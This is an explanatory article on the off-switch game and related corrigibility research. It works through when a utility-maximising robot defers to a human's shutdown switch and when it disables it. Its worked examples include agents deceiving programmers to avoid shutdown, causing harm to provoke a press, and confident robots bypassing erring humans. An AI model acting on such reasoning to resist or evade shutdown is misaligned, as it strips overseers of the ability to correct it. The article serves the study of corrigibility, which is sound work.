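# The off-switch game: what it proves about AI shutdown and how it has been retold

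## Why a machine might resist being switched off, and the question the game was built to answer

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of one robot, one human and one switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, used it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to work out when a robot does better by leaving its off switch alone and when by disabling it. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in November 2016 and published the final version in 2017 in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

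In the game, the robot has an action in mind and does not know whether the human would welcome it. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and leaving the human free to switch it off. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot which serves the human's interests never loses by deferring to a human who makes no mistakes, and that it gains by deferring if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad for her. The result needed a proof, though it may sound obvious, because a well-known argument points the other way.

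### Why a chess robot would guard its switch

The argument rests on expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the standards of whoever is choosing, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For example, someone leaving the house with a 30 per cent chance of rain might rate a dry walk with her hands free at 10, a dry walk carrying an umbrella at 8, and a soaking at 0. Taking the umbrella gives her 8 whatever the weather. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she takes it. If the chance of rain falls to 10 per cent, leaving it behind is worth 9, so she leaves it at home.

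The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied this way of choosing to machines in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. In a ten-minute summary, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he began by arguing that capable systems will come to act as if they maximise expected utility, because any other way of choosing wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws.

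If such a machine has the goal of playing chess, it will act to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because a robot that is off plays no chess and a future in which it is off therefore scores very poorly by its own measure. It doesn't need to fear death or love life to act this way. Omohundro was answering the roboticists' usual reassurance, “We can always unplug it!”, which he quotes in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). He added that a plain chess objective attaches no penalty to killing a person who keeps trying to unplug the robot.

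Omohundro used “drive” in a weak sense, to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he also noted that the logic does not apply to “perverse” goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, though he thought these irrelevant to most real systems.

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a June 2016 article for Scientific American, Russell replaced the chess example with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee, and which therefore has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody switches it off on the way. Its expected utility is 0.95 with the switch working and 1 with the switch disabled. If disabling the switch takes no effort or time, the robot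 disables it, and would do the same if the risk were one in a million. If the effort or delay would reduce its expected utility by more than 0.05, the robot leaves the switch alone, so the argument establishes an incentive that other incentives can outweigh. The slogan for this argument is “you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead”, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit to the 2016 article. Russell used it in his April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*.

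Many people found the argument absurd. Omohundro recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to shout that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was anthropomorphising or that the point held only for evolved creatures. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the opposing view, an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. Their source is a September 2015 Tech Insider interview with Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI research, also available as Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*.

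LeCun actually said, in a list of misconceptions about machine emotions, that there was no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy, and that they would not have destructive emotions unless people built them in. He did not mention off switches. He was partly answering a claim Omohundro had never made, that machines would have an instinct for survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee could be indifferent to its own existence and still guard its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. To answer Omohundro, LeCun would have needed to explain why a machine that has a goal, and can see that shutdown would defeat it, would not try to prevent shutdown. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) still argues from evolution in its subtitle: AI never had to evolve, so it did not develop a survival instinct.

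Hadfield-Menell and colleagues complained that the debate had relied largely on informal arguments. They wanted a decision problem with stated pay-offs, in which one could change an assumption and see whether the robot's best choice changed.

### The attempt to make a machine indifferent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already made one formal attempt in *Corrigibility*. Three of the four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies advanced AI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Their test case was the shutdown problem, which is to design a capable agent that shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause the instruction. They also required that any agents it builds obey the shutdown instruction, and that it otherwise do its normal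 job.

Trying to write down the agent's pay-offs shows the reason for the ban on causing the instruction. In the model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press a button or don't, and the agent acts again. A normal utility function determines the agent's score unless the button is pressed, in which case the score comes from a second function that rewards shutting down. The difficulty is deciding how large to make that reward.

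Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to an agent, shutting down earns it a reward of *c*, and there is an even chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can deceive them to cut that chance to 10 per cent, but doing so lowers the value of normal operation to 9. Behaving honestly is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* and deceiving is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so the agent does better by deceiving whenever *c* is below 7.75. If it can instead raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, with the same loss of 1, it does better by doing that whenever *c* is above 10.25. It might, for example, deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general. The range of safe rewards between the two thresholds narrows as the loss from manipulation shrinks, and if that loss is almost zero, the reward has to match the value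 of normal operation almost exactly.

Hitting that target in advance is hopeless, since the value of carrying on changes all the time (the agent might win the lottery). Armstrong's idea, utility indifference, was to have the target move. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

correction = (expected normal score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown score if somebody presses)

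With the correction in place, the agent expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed. It will not give up any of that total to change the chance of a press, and it shuts down if the button is pressed.

This correction fails in two ways that Soares and colleagues worked through. First, an agent that won't give up anything to change the odds of a press won't give up anything to keep its shutdown machinery working either. If it is writing software for heavy construction equipment, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the equipment stop when somebody presses the button, because the correction makes up for whatever it would lose. Second, the agent can have a reason to press its own button. Suppose its normal score is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that just watching the coin has an expected score of 5. Suppose the agent could also build a small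 arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the expected normal score without a press would rise to 10, and the correction would give the agent that same 10 on tails. The agent therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues concluded that no solution to the shutdown problem yet existed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw a more basic limit, writing that this approach at best makes the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. It never gives the robot a reason to keep the switch. They traced this to the 2015 model's treatment of the human's button press as, in effect, a random event. Let U_a be the proposed action's utility to the human, with being switched off set at zero. Suppose the human lets the robot proceed 80 per cent of the time, whatever the action is worth. If U_a is 10, deferring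 to the human is worth 8 and simply acting is worth 10. If U_a is −10, deferring is worth −8, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. In special cases deferring can match the better of acting and switching off, but it can never beat it.

This description of the 2015 paper is slightly rough, because in that paper the agent's first move can change the chance of a button press. But the central point holds. The programmers in that model distrust the normal utility function they have written, but the agent does not, so a press gives it no reason to think it was about to do something bad.

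### A robot paid in someone else's currency

The Berkeley group already had a framework in which human actions do carry that kind of information. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), which the same four authors published in June 2016, describes a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows what she values, but both players receive the same reward, which is hers. If the robot watches her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. Russell later called models of this family assistance games, for instance in slides for a 2020 talk at TU Wien.

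The human's actions in such a game are evidence about what she values, so she benefits from choosing them with that in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Say she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this as a strong preference for paperclips would make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her, instead of the mixed batch, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.04 less but shows the robot that she has little preference between them.

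The off-switch game is an assistance game reduced to a single exchange, in which the robot's only evidence about what the human wants is whether she presses the off switch. A fixed-objective agent, such as Russell's coffee robot, treats its stated objective as certainly correct, so it has nothing to learn from a press. But if a robot is working for the human and may have misjudged what she wants, a press is a sign that its action was a mistake, provided she chooses well. Stopping then serves the robot's own objective. The game was built to find out how unsure the robot has to be, and how good the human's judgement has to be, for the robot to gain by leaving the off switch working.

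Russell had sketched the answer in the Scientific American article, a few paragraphs after the coffee robot. A machine whose only purpose is to realise human values, and which is uncertain what those are, has “a positive incentive to keep the off switch intact”. The coffee robot shows what goes wrong without that uncertainty, so it is only half of the article's argument.

Before the off-switch game existed, Soares and colleagues had considered building an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and judged that this was unlikely to be enough. In their example, which they called overly simplistic, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and assume that they can just express dissatisfaction if it misbehaves. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it will diligently find out. Soares and colleagues would still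 expect it to resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging, because it is uncertain only about the details and the mistake is in how the programmers told it to work out what is good. The off-switch game excludes this mistake by assuming that the robot aims to maximise the human's actual utility.

The result depends on conditions about the robot's goal, its uncertainty and the human's judgement. Some people who retell it get it backwards, citing the game as showing that AI will resist shutdown. Others overstate it by dropping the conditions or by presenting the game as a solution to the shutdown problem.

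## The game when the human never makes a mistake

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) tells the off-switch game as a story about booking a hotel. Robbie, a robot that works as Harriet's personal assistant, is thinking of booking her into an expensive hotel but doesn't know how much she would like it at that price. It can book at once, withdraw from the booking, or explain the plan to Harriet and wait, so that she can switch it off before it books.

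In this version, Harriet always knows whether she wants the room and always acts accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved their first theorem for this case, and the proof takes only a few lines. The result changes when the human makes mistakes, as real people do.

### Who moves, and what each choice pays

Before either player moves, chance fixes U_a, the utility of the proposed action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) represents this as an opening move by a third player, Nature. The human sees this move, but the robot does not. The robot has only a belief, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of U_a. The original paper assumes that these match the actual probabilities with which chance picks U_a.

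The robot moves next. If it acts, it bypasses the human, for example by disabling the switch, and she gets U_a whatever she does. If it switches itself off, she gets 0. If it defers, which the paper writes as w(a), it proposes the action to her and waits. She can then press the switch and get 0, or let the robot carry on and get U_a. Once she allows the action, the rules give the robot no chance to do anything else.

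| The robot's choice | The human presses the switch | The human does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U_a |
| Act | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Each cell in this table needs only one number, instead of the usual one per player, because the robot's score is the human's utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the set-up with the principal–agent problems that economists study, in which a company has to design wages so that an employee with his own interests will act in the company's interest. Robbie has no interests of its own, so Harriet doesn't need to offer it incentives. Any conflict between them has to come from Robbie being wrong about what is good for her.

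The zero is a convention, so if Harriet would rate her trip 70 with the hotel and 50 if Robbie dropped the matter, U_a is the difference, 20.

The human's decision affects the payoff only when the robot defers. A rational human in this model allows the action if U_a is zero or more and stops it if U_a is below zero. To do that, she has to know what the action is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she can't write her preferences down correctly for the robot, so it may still be unsure of that value when the game begins.

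In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that the wider family of assistance games also assumes people know their own preferences, and he called this assumption “wrong but perhaps useful”. He gave the example of someone from a society without tea or coffee. A robot would be wrong to assume she prefers the first drink she picks, since she has to try both before her choices show much about what she likes.

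### The incentive to defer

The theorem needs a measure of how much the robot gains by deferring. Write π(U_a) for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its utility is U_a, and E for an average over the robot's belief. A robot that defers gets U_a if she lets it proceed and nothing if she doesn't, so deferring is worth E[π(U_a) × U_a]. Acting is worth E[U_a] and switching off is worth 0. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

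Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

The paper's equation for Δ, and everything the paper derives from it, compares deferring with the better of acting and switching off. The text above the equation mistakenly describes Δ as the difference in value between acting and the next best option.

In Russell's example, Robbie believes that every value from −40 to +60 is equally likely, so the average is 10. If the only choices were to book or to drop out, Robbie would book, despite a 40 per cent chance of making Harriet unhappy.

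If Robbie asks first, there is a 40 per cent chance that Harriet hates the idea and switches Robbie off, which is worth 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that she lets Robbie go ahead, in which case U_a lies between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. Deferring is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

The gain of 8 comes entirely from the bookings that Harriet stops. She stops 40 per cent of all bookings, and those would have left her 20 worse off on average.

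### The theorem and its proof

By Theorem 1, if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes. If the robot also assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad, Δ is positive and deferring is better than any other choice.

If the hotel is worth 25 to Harriet (U_a = 25), booking it gives her 25, and so does deferring to her, because she says yes. If it is worth −15, booking gives her −15, while deferring gives her 0, because she stops the robot. Whatever the value of U_a, deferring yields the larger of U_a and 0, so it does at least as well as acting or switching off. Because this holds for every value, it also holds on average, regardless of the probabilities the robot assigns to those values. The theorem therefore covers every belief the robot might have about U_a.

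Deferring does better than acting when U_a is below zero, and better than switching off when U_a is above zero. A robot that thinks both are possible therefore expects to do better by deferring than by either acting or switching off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get there by algebra, which also gives the size of the gain. Subtracting the larger of two numbers is the same as taking the smaller of two differences, so Δ is the smaller of what deferring gains over acting and what it gains over switching off. With a rational human, the gain over acting is the harm she prevents by pressing the switch, and the gain over switching off is the benefit she lets through:

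harm prevented = (average size of the harm if U_a < 0) × (probability that U_a < 0)

benefit let through = (average U_a if U_a > 0) × (probability that U_a > 0)

Δ = min{harm prevented, benefit let through}

For the hotel, the harm prevented is 20 × 0.4 = 8 and the benefit let through is 30 × 0.6 = 18, so Δ is 8 again. Neither product can be negative, and both are positive if the belief assigns some probability to values above zero and some to values below it.

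### Which doubts count

The beliefs in this table are all uniform and span 100 points, so Robbie is equally unsure in every row by the usual statistical measures of spread. The theorem is easy to misremember as “an uncertain robot defers”.

| Belief about U_a | Act | Switch off | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to +40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −50 to +50 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
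| −10 to +90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| +5 to +105 | 55 | 0 | 55 | 0 |

Robbie's incentive to ask is strongest when good and bad outcomes balance, and it shrinks as Robbie becomes more confident about whether U_a is positive or negative. The belief from −10 to +90 comes from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025). With that belief, Robbie is 90 per cent sure that Harriet wants the hotel, and asking is still better, but only by half a point.

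When Robbie believes the hotel's value to Harriet is between +5 and +105, it doesn't know whether the stay will be mildly pleasant or the best of her life, but it is certain she will be glad of it. She would never press the switch, so asking her gives the same 55 as booking, and Δ is 0. Δ is also 0 if every possible value is negative, because a rational Harriet would always stop the booking, so deferring to her is worth the same as Robbie switching itself off.

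So the robot has a reason to leave the human the switch only if it is unsure whether its action is good or bad for her, not just how good it is. Russell states the general condition correctly in *Human Compatible*, where Robbie the robot will prefer to leave Harriet the switch unless it is completely certain that it is about to do what she would do herself. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that an uncertain robot has a “non-negative incentive” to allow itself to be switched off, which includes the possibility of no incentive at all.

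When the incentive is zero, Robbie loses nothing by leaving the switch working and nothing by disabling it, and the theorem doesn't determine which it will do. Either choice is harmless as long as Robbie's belief is right, because Harriet would have said yes anyway. But the paper's assumption that Robbie has the odds right matters here. If the hotel would in fact leave her 20 worse off, and Robbie's belief excluded that possibility from the start, nothing in its calculation gives it a reason to ask.

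In their plots, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use beliefs that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Δ rises as the curve gets wider if the average is fixed, and falls as the average moves away from zero if the width is fixed. A bell curve gives some probability to every value, so the robot's incentive is always above zero, though it can be tiny. With a standard deviation of 0.25, Δ is about 0.1 if the average is 0, and about 0.0001 if the average is 0.75.

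### Asking as free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as “exactly analogous” to the older theorem that free information never has negative expected value. I. J. Good published a short proof of the theorem in 1967. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms traces the idea back through L. J. Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

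Suppose someone has to choose between several acts and loses nothing by running an experiment first. If she waits for the result, she can pick a different act for each possible result. She can also pick the same act whatever the result, which is equivalent to choosing now, so waiting can't leave her worse off on average. She expects to gain from waiting if she thinks there is some chance of a result that would change her mind.

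In the hotel story, asking Harriet is the experiment. Robbie's estimate of what the room is worth to her rises from 10 to 30 if she approves and falls to −20 if she objects. Because Robbie wants what is good for her, it would no longer want to book after an objection. Her answer is worth 8 to Robbie because an objection would change its decision. If Robbie already knows that she will say yes, as when it believes the room's value to her is between +5 and +105, her answer can't change the decision and is worth nothing. Skyrms notes the same exception in Good's theorem, where the gain is zero if every result would lead to the same act or if the result is already certain.

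Neth points out that the analogy between deferring and learning is imperfect, because someone who learns a fact can still choose what to do afterwards and a robot that defers can't. If Harriet presses the switch, Robbie is off and can't consider her answer and then book the room anyway. This makes no difference when the human is rational, since she does exactly what the robot would have done had it learned her answer. If her answers can mislead, deferring to her and learning her answer can lead to different actions.

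Good's theorem also depends on the information being free, so it assumes that running the experiment doesn't change what it tests. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. In the off-switch game, asking Harriet about the hotel doesn't change its value to her, but Neth notes that making a real proposal might change the preferences it was meant to reveal.

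Asking also takes up Harriet's time. Russell suggests adding a penalty for this, which makes a nearly certain robot less inclined to bother her. In the table, with the belief from −40 to +60, Robbie asks if the penalty is less than 8. With the belief from −10 to +90, it goes ahead without her if the penalty is more than 0.5. Russell thinks this is as it should be, and that if Harriet is grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be surprised if Robbie occasionally does things she doesn't like. That seems fair for a hotel booking, but it means that a robot's willingness to leave its switch working depends on how much weight it gives to a few seconds of somebody's attention.

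### Why a switch pressed at random gives no such incentive

Harriet lets 60 per cent of the possible bookings through. If a device replaced her and let the same share through at random, deferring to it would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 less than booking outright. The device would stop Robbie as often as Harriet does, but Δ would fall from 8 to −4 because the device would stop good bookings as well as the bad ones that Harriet stops.

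Deferring to any device that ignores U_a is worth a fixed fraction of E[U_a], so it can at best tie with the better of acting and switching off, as with the random button press in the 2015 shutdown model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give lightning as an example of a shutdown unrelated to the action's merits. A lightning strike leaves Robbie's estimate of the hotel at 10 and only prevents a booking that was probably a good idea. Robbie would therefore have reason to fit a surge protector while leaving Harriet's switch alone.

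Uncertainty alone gives Robbie no reason to accept being switched off by lightning. It is a standard result that an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward can replace its uncertainty with an average and behave exactly as before. If Robbie can't find out more, being unsure whether the hotel is worth −40 or +60 leads to the same booking as being certain that it is worth 10. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this replacement is no longer valid when further evidence about the true objective may arrive. A rational human's press of the switch is such evidence, so the theorem depends on both the human's judgement and the robot's uncertainty.

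### One decision, with the objective given

Theorem 1 shows which of three choices has the highest expected utility for a robot whose objective is already the human's utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the robot has this objective “by design”, and the proof assumes this. The proof includes no method for giving a machine that objective or checking whether a machine has it.

"The Off-Switch Game" compares its game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, another simple model of many messier situations. The paper predicts that its main lesson, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, will carry over to settings with many people and machines, deception and physical coercion. That may be right, but the theorem covers only a single interaction between one robot and one human.

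The theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility, so it does not describe how trained systems behave. Neth remarks that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, obviously corresponds to expected-utility maximisation. Experiments are needed to find out what a language model does when someone tries to shut it down. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved the result again for a version in which the robot first learns from preferences that the human reports. In that version too, the robot always stays under the human's supervision if she is rational.

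Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their model is limited because the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. Suppose Robbie could instead disable the switch, read through years of Harriet's hotel reviews and then decide. If the reviews were enough for Robbie to work out what she wants, this option would be worth 18, the same as deferring, and Robbie would have no reason to prefer leaving the switch alone. If reading had no downside and asking took even a moment of Harriet's time, Robbie would do better to disable the switch and read.

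## The game when the human errs, and what doubt costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board shouldn't let the child switch it off. The car has very little doubt about its task, which is to drive safely to the school. A toddler probably wouldn't recognise a fault in its driving and would be even less likely to respond sensibly. They add that the problem is the toddler's limited capacity to reason, so the example doesn't justify denying the switch to an adult with a physical disability.

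Theorem 1 doesn't cover a human who errs, because it assumes she stops every bad action and no good ones. Even adults fall short of that. Wängberg and colleagues mention people whose preferences are inconsistent and people who can't process information fast enough, as in millisecond stock trading. If the human can err, deferring to her can do harm as well as good, and the robot has to weigh the two.

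### Errors at a fixed rate

The simplest erring human makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability e, whatever the action is worth. Suppose Harriet is like this, and Robbie believes that the hotel is worth between −40 and +60 to her. If she chooses correctly, deferring is worth 18, as before. If she chooses wrongly, she stops the good bookings and lets the bad ones through. The bad ones make up 40 per cent of the total and average −20, so deferring is then worth −8. Overall, deferring is worth

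(1 − e) × 18 + e × (−8) = 18 − 26e

Booking without asking is worth 10, so Robbie does better by deferring as long as Harriet's error rate, e, is below 8/26, or about 31 per cent.

Harriet has much less room for error if Robbie believes the value is between −10 and +90. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41e and booking is worth 40, so deferring is better only if her error rate, e, is below about 1.2 per cent, a threshold that Neth also calculates. If she errs one time in fifty, Robbie books without asking.

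The same calculation works for any belief. The two quantities from Theorem 1 are the harm a faultless Harriet would prevent and the benefit she would let through. Deferring is the best choice if e is below the smaller quantity divided by the sum of the two.

| Belief about U_a | Act | Defer | Robbie defers if e is below | Otherwise Robbie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to +40 | −10 | 8 − 26e | 31% | switches itself off |
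| −50 to +50 | 0 | 12.5 − 25e | 50% | acts or switches itself off |
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | 31% | acts |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | 1.2% | acts |
| +5 to +105 | 55 | 55 − 55e | 0% | acts |
| exactly 10 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% | acts |

In the last two rows, deferring ties with acting if Harriet never errs and loses if she ever does.

The threshold is only 1.2 per cent because, at higher error rates, the hotels Harriet rejects are on average worth booking. Suppose she errs 2 per cent of the time and Robbie proposes 1,000 hotels, of which it expects 900 to be good and 100 to be bad. She objects to 98 of the bad ones and, by mistake, to 18 of the good ones. The bad ones are worth -5 each to her on average, and the good ones +45. The 116 hotels she rejects are therefore worth about +2.8 each on average, so Robbie would still choose to book after she objects, but it can't if it has deferred,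 because she has switched it off.

It also matters which way Harriet errs. Wängberg and colleagues let her judge good actions less reliably than bad ones, or the reverse. Suppose her only mistake is to approve hotels that she later regrets. Robbie would have booked those anyway, so asking her never does worse than booking outright, however often she does this. Robbie has a reason to book without asking only if she sometimes switches it off when the hotel is good. If Robbie would otherwise switch itself off, only her mistaken approvals count against asking.

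### Errors that shrink as the stakes rise

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which the human is mostly wrong about things that hardly matter. The probability that she lets the action go ahead is

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

Here exp is the exponential function, and β, which has the same units as utility, measures how prone she is to error. If β is 10, Harriet approves a hotel worth 1 to her only 52 per cent of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. She approves a hotel worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time and one worth 30 about 95 per cent of the time. She wrongly approves a hotel worth −20 about 12 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero she becomes the faultless human of Theorem 1, and as it grows without limit her choice becomes a coin toss. (Readers who turn to the later version of this analysis in Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The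 Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral dissertation, should note that β has the opposite meaning there, so a higher β means a more reliable human.)

Robbie can tolerate many more mistakes from this kind of human. For the belief from −10 to +90, asking and booking have equal expected value when β is about 6.6. Harriet then makes the wrong choice about 8 per cent of the time, more than six times the 1.2 per cent that Robbie could tolerate when her errors came at a fixed rate. Most of her errors now concern hotels that she would only slightly like or dislike, so they do little harm. So even for a single belief, there is no single error rate above which a robot should bypass a human.

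The formula assumes that people judge best when the most is at stake. That is plausible for choosing a hotel, but less so for a complicated plan with enormous consequences, where a person may have no idea what she is approving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the formula as a model of only a very simple kind of error, and Wängberg and colleagues object that its assumption is often not a natural one.

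### Theorem 2

The second theorem separates the robot's incentive to defer into a gain and a loss. It assumes that the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ²E[dπ/dU] − |μ|Pr(C)

The mean μ is the robot's best estimate of what the action is worth, and |μ| is the absolute value of that estimate. C is the event that the human corrects the robot, overruling what it would have done by itself, and Pr(C) is its probability. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so the human corrects it by letting it act.

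The product |μ|Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The other term is what it gains because corrections aren't random. In that term, dπ/dU is the slope of the human's response, or how much more likely she is to allow the action if it becomes slightly better for her. E averages this slope over the robot's belief, and σ² is the variance of that belief. The robot therefore gains most from deferring when its doubts are large and the human's choices depend strongly on what the action is worth.

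For example, suppose Robbie's best estimate for the hotel is 10, with a standard deviation of 30, and Harriet's β is 10. The average slope is then about 0.011, so the first term is 900 × 0.011 = 9.9. Harriet stops about 39 per cent of bookings, so the second term is 10 × 0.39 = 3.9. Δ is therefore 6.0, compared with 7.6 if she never erred. If Robbie were much surer of its estimate, with a standard deviation of 5, the first term would be about 0.5 and the second 2.8. Δ would then be −2.3, and Robbie would book without asking. This is roughly the position of the car with the toddler, which combines a confident machine with an unreliable human.

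If μ is zero, the second term disappears and the robot has no idea whether to act. It then gains by deferring to anyone whose choices follow this formula, however large β is, because even a slight tendency to choose correctly is better than none. If the average slope is negative, the human is on average more likely to stop the action the better it is for her, and the robot always loses by deferring.

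The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions to show that deferring is worth μE[π] + σ²E[dπ/dU]. If μ is positive, subtracting the value of acting, μ, leaves −μ(1 − E[π]) plus the variance term. If μ is negative, subtracting the value of switching off, zero, leaves μE[π] plus the variance term. In both cases, the first term equals −|μ|Pr(C). The proof sketch by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assigns these two cases to the wrong signs of μ, but the theorem is correct.

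Theorem 2 holds for any smooth pattern of human error, but only if the robot's belief is normally distributed. Wängberg and colleagues removed that restriction and showed that the best choice depends only on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and how reliable the human is in each of those two cases. Their version is less elegant but easier to apply, and the hotel calculations with a fixed error rate are examples of it.

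### A robot with no doubt

When a robot is certain of U_a, deferring is the best choice, or ties for best, if and only if the human is rational (Corollary 1).

To derive this from the definition of Δ, suppose the robot knows that the action is worth u. Deferring is worth π(u) × u. If u is positive, acting is worth u, so deferring loses u × (1 − π(u)). If u is negative, switching off is worth 0, so deferring loses |u| × π(u). Deferring is therefore never better than the robot choosing for itself, and it is equally good only if the human is certain to make the right choice. If Robbie is certain that the hotel is worth 10 and Harriet errs one time in a thousand, deferring is worth 9.99 and booking is worth 10.

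The equation printed in the paper has its two cases swapped. Read literally, it gives the robot a zero or positive incentive to defer to any human, which contradicts the corollary. Hadfield-Menell printed the cases correctly in the dissertation, but the error in the proof of Theorem 2 remains there. Wängberg and colleagues made a different error in their summary, writing that a certain robot's incentive is positive if and only if the human is rational, when it is actually zero with a rational human.

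A robot certain of U_a is a fixed-objective agent, like the coffee robot. In their abstract, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that such agents have an incentive to disable the off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. This is the one result in the paper that supports talk of machines resisting shutdown. More exactly, the agents have this incentive only if they think the action is good. One that thinks the action is bad will switch itself off instead, so that the human can't approve the action by mistake.

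The incentive can also be tiny. When Harriet errs one time in a thousand, Robbie gains only 0.01 by bypassing her, so a slight penalty for disabling the switch would outweigh the gain, as with the coffee robot. The game has no such penalty, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave a version with one to future work.

In the model, bypassing Harriet is good for her. The robot is certain, and it is also right, because the paper assumes that its belief matches the actual odds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the corollary unsurprising because a robot that knows exactly what to do should stop a human from getting it wrong. The example of the toddler's car is meant to be reassuring in the same way.

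The robot's certainty is dangerous when it is unfounded. Suppose Robbie is certain that the hotel is worth 10 to Harriet, but she knows that it is worth −15. If she can reach the switch, she will press it, and she will be right. But Robbie counts any press as an error, so if it can predict her choice, it will conclude that she is bad at choosing. The more reliably she makes the right choice, the more Robbie expects to gain by bypassing her. "Perfectly rational" in the corollary therefore amounts to "certain to agree with the robot", a condition that a human is unlikely to meet when the robot has the wrong objective.

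Knowing Harriet's tastes exactly wouldn't remove the problem either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot can know a human's utility function and still not know something about the world that the human does. For example, Harriet may have heard that the hotel flooded last night.

The solution in *The Off-Switch Game* is to make the robot uncertain, and an uncertain Robbie was willing to ask a Harriet who was wrong 30 per cent of the time. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell, describes a machine that disables its switch because someone might press it by accident, and presents convincing the machine that the human is perfectly rational as the “only solution” to the game. That is true for a fixed-objective agent, but not for an uncertain one.

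### Why not make the robot as doubtful as possible?

If doubt gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch enabled, a cautious designer might want to add as much doubt as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this idea with a modified game in which a designer programs a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how much customers' preferences vary, and each customer can give the robot a rough estimate of their own preferences. The designer could program the robot to treat these estimates as very unreliable, so that it stays unsure.

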